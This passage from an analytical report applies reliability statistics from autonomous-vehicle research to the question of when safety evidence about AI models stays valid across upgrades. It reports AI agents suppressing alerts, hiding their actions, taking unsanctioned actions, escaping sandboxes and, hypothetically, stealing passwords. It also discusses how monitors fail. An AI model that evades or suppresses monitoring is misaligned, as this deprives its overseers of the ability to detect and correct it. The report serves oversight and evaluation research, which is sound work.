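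If an assessor is 90% confident that a change did no harm, no amount of failure-free operation before the change can guarantee more than 90% confidence in the new version on its first day. Further confidence has to come from the new version's own record. Suppose a regulator requires fewer than one failure per million runs, and the engineering goal was one per ten million. Even with an extremely long failure-free record for the old version, this assessor would need about 830,000 failure-free runs of the new one to be 95% confident that it meets the regulator's requirement. Without the old record, an assessor who was 50% confident that the new version met the engineering goal would need about 3.3 million.

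Old evidence may be worth much less when the record is shorter. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter situations then replace only about 120 summer ones. An AI developer could do a similar calculation when an unchanged model gets new users, if it knew how often they gave the model risky tasks.

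The assumption that a change did no harm is much harder to justify for a new model. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that engineers may change a car to improve its performance, which doesn't necessarily make it safer. Most new frontier models are also changes meant to improve performance. The UK simulation included five cases in which one version followed another at the same developer. The attack rate rose in two of them and fell in three, and one of the falls was small enough to be due to chance. Five cases from a single test can't establish how often new models are worse, and they don't support 90% confidence that the next one won't be.

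### Expanding use in stages

Developers can also start with a few users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows that how far a company can rely on a clean record depends on how confident it was at the start. If it was 92% confident that its car had no fault that could cause an accident, then after any period without accidents it can be 95% confident that five times as much further driving will also be accident-free. If it was only 82% confident, it can be 95% confident only about the same amount of driving again.

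A growing fleet uses up this allowance sooner. If the company adds cars at a constant rate, a year without an accident supports about another year and a half, rather than five. Use of AI agents can grow much faster. If a developer's agent runs doubled every three months, five times the past total would last just under eight months, however long the developer had already gone without an accident.

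The developer would probably replace its model before then anyway. Bishop and colleagues assume a constant probability of failure, so their results hold only between upgrades unless the company can convincingly show that an upgrade does not reduce safety. They also doubt that anyone could be highly confident that a complex car for public roads has no dangerous faults, though they find such confidence more plausible for simple vehicles in places such as mines. A frontier model is much more like the complex car. Expanding in stages still limits how many people a bad model can harm, but the calculation does not justify the same confidence in the next model.

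### How much detail the records need

Even between upgrades, records can mislead if they omit the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The paper uses "fidelity" to mean how much detail the data contain, and examines what happens if the log records a failure but not its type.

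Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before failing once. An assessor who knows the type of failure may then need about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. A calculation that ignores the type requires only about a thousandth as many, although it was meant to be cautious. Under weaker prior beliefs, no number of correct decisions would be enough. The assessor might have believed that a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, so a single missed danger would be strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one.

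An AI developer's log might record a "safeguard error" without saying whether the safeguard blocked a harmless command or let an agent steal passwords. If the type of error is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every combination of failures that fits the log and using the lowest result. It is better to record the type when the error occurs, along with the software version and the conditions, so that later researchers can select comparable runs.

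### Findings that may outlast a model

Some findings about a developer may stay valid longer than findings about its models. How quickly a company detects and reports incidents, whether it keeps its logs and whether staff can stop a run all depend partly on people, budgets and rules. These might change more slowly than a model's attack rate, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The incidents of 2026 offer only weak support. Anthropic was slow to find both the January break-in and the false murder tip, which involved different models, so the delays may be due to the company's monitoring. But both cases were found in the same series of searches, so they are not independent.

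There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, so a June assessment of its detection would have been out of date by September. Detection also depends on the model, since a more capable agent may be better at hiding what it does or at suppressing alerts, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

A repeated study could test the hypothesis. Each time one of six developers introduced a new model, auditors would plant incidents and record what share the company found and how long it took. They would order the company, without warning, to stop a harmless run, and time the response. They would request the logs of randomly chosen runs from six months earlier. They would also measure how often the new model took unsanctioned actions on a fixed set of tasks.

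After six generations, the auditors would have 30 pairs of successive measurements. The hypothesis would gain support if a developer that detected incidents well with one model usually did so with the next, while attack rates changed unpredictably. If detection varied as much between one developer's models as between developers, the evidence about detection would go out of date as quickly as the evidence about attacks. The auditors would have to plant enough incidents to tell real changes from noise. If a company finds 80% of 50 planted incidents, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with about four points for 400. The results could also be used to discount each kind of evidence at its own rate, instead of assuming that all of it loses half its value.

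### Keeping old evidence usable

Developers can make evidence from different model generations easier to compare by keeping their definitions stable, because a narrower definition of an escape lowers the count even if nothing else changes. When a definition has to change, they can count by both the old and new versions for one generation.

Developers can also keep logs for longer than it takes to discover an incident. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, the ones from the January break-in would have been gone by early May, three months before anyone found them. Developers can also run new monitors on old logs.

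The most informative step is to test old and new models, each with both the old and the new safeguards. For example, a developer could run each combination 1,000 times in a sealed environment and count the escapes.

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 10 |
| New model | 90 | 60 |

The table shows that the new safeguards reduced escapes by 75% with the old model but by only a third with the new one, so a test on the old model alone would have greatly overstated how much they help now. Someone who compared only the old model with the old safeguards and the new model with the new ones would see escapes rise from 40 to 60, and might conclude that the new safeguards were useless. To run the full comparison, the developer has to keep the old model and the old safeguards available for testing after it has stopped using them.
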